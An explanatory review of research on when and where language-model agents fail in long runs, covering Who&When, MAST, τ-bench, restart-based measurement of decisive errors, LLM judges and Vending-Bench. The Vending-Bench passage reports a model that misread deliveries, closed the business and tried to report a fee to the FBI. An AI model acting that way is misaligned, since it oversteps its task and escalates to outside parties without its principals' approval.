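*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When dataset, which contains 184 failed runs by 127 teams of language-model agents. The tasks are questions from GAIA and AssistantBench, another test of web research. Three experts spent 84 hours choosing one responsible agent and one decisive step per run. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and discussed those until they agreed, so the final labels have no independent measure of agreement.

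Zhang and colleagues define the decisive error as the earliest one whose correction would have led to success if the agents had acted correctly from then on. Taken literally, this is always the first error, because agents that correct it and make no others will succeed at any solvable task. In the airline example, it would be step 2, even though the agent recovered from that error. Under the written guidelines, however, the experts were to choose the agent that made the most serious mistake, so the labels probably mix first errors with decisive ones.

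The Who&When paper does not report how these errors are distributed over the run. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, calculated from the labels that the errors came on average 37% of the way through the 126 short runs (5 to 10 steps) and 46% of the way through the other 58 (up to 130 steps). *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) also describes the errors as tending to come early. But in a ten-step run, a constant 14% chance of such an error at each step, given none before it, would also give an average of 37%, so early steps need not be riskier.

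Rahman and colleagues labelled longer runs, averaging 28 steps in software engineering and 33 in computer use. Two annotators independently looked for the first mistake in each of 2,518 runs, and their agreement on which step it was had a kappa of 0.73. The first mistakes were spread over a wide range of steps. In about 43% of failed runs, the failure built up gradually, with no single turning point.

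Language models then sorted the labelled mistakes into new mistakes and consequences of earlier ones. The share of new mistakes fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third. Counting all wrong steps would therefore overstate how often agents make new mistakes late in a run.

Recovery depended heavily on feedback from the environment. Software-engineering agents overlooked 76% of their mistakes but still solved 72% of tasks, because failing tests and error messages exposed problems they had missed. Computer-use agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of tasks, because their environment gave them less help finding a working fix.

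*Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) found many first errors in both the earliest and the latest parts of failed runs. The type of step may partly explain this pattern, because agents erred more often when making decisions and finalising answers than when retrieving information. Errors also occurred in 36.9% of successful runs, so the presence of an error does not by itself explain why a run failed.

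In 2025, Cemri and colleagues introduced the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which classifies what went wrong in teams of agents. They derived its 14 types of failure from 150 runs, with a kappa of 0.88, according to *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026). *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports that a language model labelled the full collection of 1,642 runs from seven software frameworks. That model was 94% accurate against expert labels, with a kappa of 0.77, according to *Ask Your Advisor* (2026).

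MAST links each type of failure to the stage at which it typically arises. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) lists these stages as before, during and after execution. The classification does not identify the step at which a particular run went wrong, so it does not show how first errors are distributed.

*Where LLM Agents Fail and How They Can Learn from Failures* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines a taxonomy with a labelled benchmark and gives agents feedback on the root cause of a failure to help them recover. Rahman and colleagues class it among studies of short or synthetic tasks, which are less informative about long runs.

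### When there is no decisive step

Some runs fail because the agent stops too soon, without doing anything irreversible. Naagarajan and Streif studied this in τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench, where the final state of a database determines success. For each failed run, they looked for the earliest database change after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right result. By this standard, the airline agent fails at step 5.

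Only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%) had a confirmed decisive step. In the others, the agent gave up while the goal was still within reach, for instance by handing the customer over to a human. The researchers then labelled the point where it gave up, which is near the end by definition. In three of the five groups of runs tested, a rule that always chose the last step matched the label 67% to 96% of the time. Among failures with a confirmed decisive step, the labels were in the middle of the run.

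The results in the table range from the early faults that Wang and colleagues identified to the late labels in τ-bench. The second row comes from an experiment in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026).

| Failed runs | What the researchers located | Typical position in the run |
|---|---|---|
| 95 runs by teams of agents | Origin of the fault | Median 18% |
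| 47 software-repair runs | Largest drop in the chance of success | Median 28% |
| Who&When, 126 short runs | Labelled decisive error | Mean 37% |
| Who&When, 58 other runs | Labelled decisive error | Mean 46% |
| 120 software-repair runs | Labelled decisive step | Mean 59% |
| τ-bench, five groups of runs | Decisive step or point of giving up | Means from 66% to 100% |

Both sets of software-repair runs use SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems, but the agents and the methods for locating the error differ. The difference between 28% and 59% is therefore weak evidence about when agents in general fail.

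### Restarting an agent partway through a failed run

Shen and colleagues measured the decisive error by experiment. They reconstructed the state of the software at many points in a failed run, restarted the agent from each point several times, and counted how often it succeeded. If V(t) is the chance of success after step t, the damage done by step t is

V(t − 1) − V(t)

In a failed run, these drops add up to the agent's initial chance of success. They are similar to the terms in the performance difference lemma, except that the agent itself makes all the later decisions.

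In restarts of one run, the agent succeeded 9 times out of 32 from just before step 6 and 0 times out of 32 from just after it. At that step, it had run a file search that led it to the wrong part of the program. It had not yet changed any code, so a perfect agent could still have solved the task from there.

The researchers analysed 47 failed runs by an open model, Qwen3.6-27B, using about 331 restarts per run. They classed 17 failures as *cliffs*, in which a single drop accounted for at least half of the loss, and the other 30 as *erosions*. The largest drop came a median of 28% of the way through the run, and in 35 runs it came at or before the agent's first edit.

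This is earlier than a constant hazard would predict. Runs of these tasks succeeded 44% of the time on average, and with a constant hazard and that success rate, half of the fatal errors would come in the first 40% of the run. The hazard may therefore fall during a run, but the errors may also look early because failed runs often continue long after the fatal error. Of the 47 runs, 18 continued to the 100-step limit, which makes an error at any given step look earlier as a share of the run.

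The step limit also affects the measurement, because an agent that restarts late has fewer steps left. In ten runs retested with the full 100 steps for every restart, the largest drop stayed within three steps of its original position in six and came later in the other four. Even with hundreds of restarts, the method is imprecise. In simulations based on the measured curves, it found the exact decisive step only 28% of the time.

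The sample is also selective, because the researchers studied only tasks that the agent had solved in two to six of its eight attempts. Of the 150 tasks, the agent solved 77 in every attempt and 28 in none. If the agent never solves a task, its chance of success cannot drop during a run, so this method cannot find a decisive error there.

Shen and colleagues also asked four language models to mark the first mistake in each run. At 66% of the steps the models marked, the agent's chance of success did not drop. A human annotator did little better, as the chance did not drop at 5 of 10 tested steps. Some of these steps may be real errors that the agent would usually have repaired, like the search for Thursday flights. Others were probably not errors, since two of the models also marked a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs.

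### Why long runs are hard to label

Researchers need accurate labels for long runs to find out whether errors become more common late in a run, but long runs are the hardest to label. Fan and colleagues tested 20 language models as judges. The best one located the first error, or correctly found none, in 65.8% of runs. The judges' accuracy at this task fell by 11 to 22 percentage points on the longest quarter of runs in each benchmark. In the Who&When study, accuracy at finding the decisive step dropped to nearly zero on runs of 93 to 130 steps.

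Some decline is inevitable because a longer run has more steps to choose from. The judges' mistakes can also bias the apparent timing of errors. Suppose a judge reads a run in order, wrongly flags 2% of correct steps and stops at the first step it flags. If the first real error is at step 51, there is a 64% chance that the judge stops before reaching it and reports an error too early.

The judges in Shen and colleagues' study disagreed in this way about the same 47 failed runs. The median position of the first mistake was 23% of the way through the run with GPT-6 Astra as the judge, 39% with GPT-5.5 and 47% with o3. The choice of judge could therefore determine whether a study concludes that agents fail early or around the middle.

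Human annotators are more consistent, but they also disagree about exact steps. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three people with software-engineering experience looked for the earliest point where intervening could have helped. All three chose the same point in 74% of cases, and at least two agreed in 96%.

### Breakdowns over very long runs

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests language models on much longer runs managing a simulated vending machine business. Ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee are easy, but a run can exceed 20 million tokens. Some models made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that broke down.

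These breakdowns typically began when a model misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet assumed that goods had arrived before they had. When it could not restock the machine, it decided to close the business and then tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI. Models rarely recovered from these breakdowns.

Backlund and Petersson found no clear correlation between when a model broke down and when its context window filled up, so a full window does not seem to be the main cause. Self-conditioning, which Sinha and colleagues demonstrated by planting errors in a model's history, could explain why a small misunderstanding grew into a long breakdown. But Vending-Bench did not isolate that effect, and a model might also persist because it never discovered its original mistake.

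### Success with human help

In real work, people often step in before an error ruins the run. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) that over half of OpenAI's successful agent tasks lasting 4 to 8 hours needed human intervention. The success rate for such tasks therefore reflects the work of both the agent and its supervisors.

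Suppose an agent has a 20% chance per hour of making an error that would ruin the task. Working alone, it would complete an eight-hour task about 17% of the time. If a supervisor catches and repairs four out of five of these errors, the success rate rises to 72%, although the agent makes errors just as often. About three quarters of the successful runs would have needed at least one repair.

OpenAI's figure does not show that its agents have error rates like these. An intervention may rescue a failing run, but it may also supply a missing preference or approve an action the agent had already chosen correctly. To measure how errors compound, researchers would need a record of what each intervention changed, and ideally a second copy of the run that continued without it.
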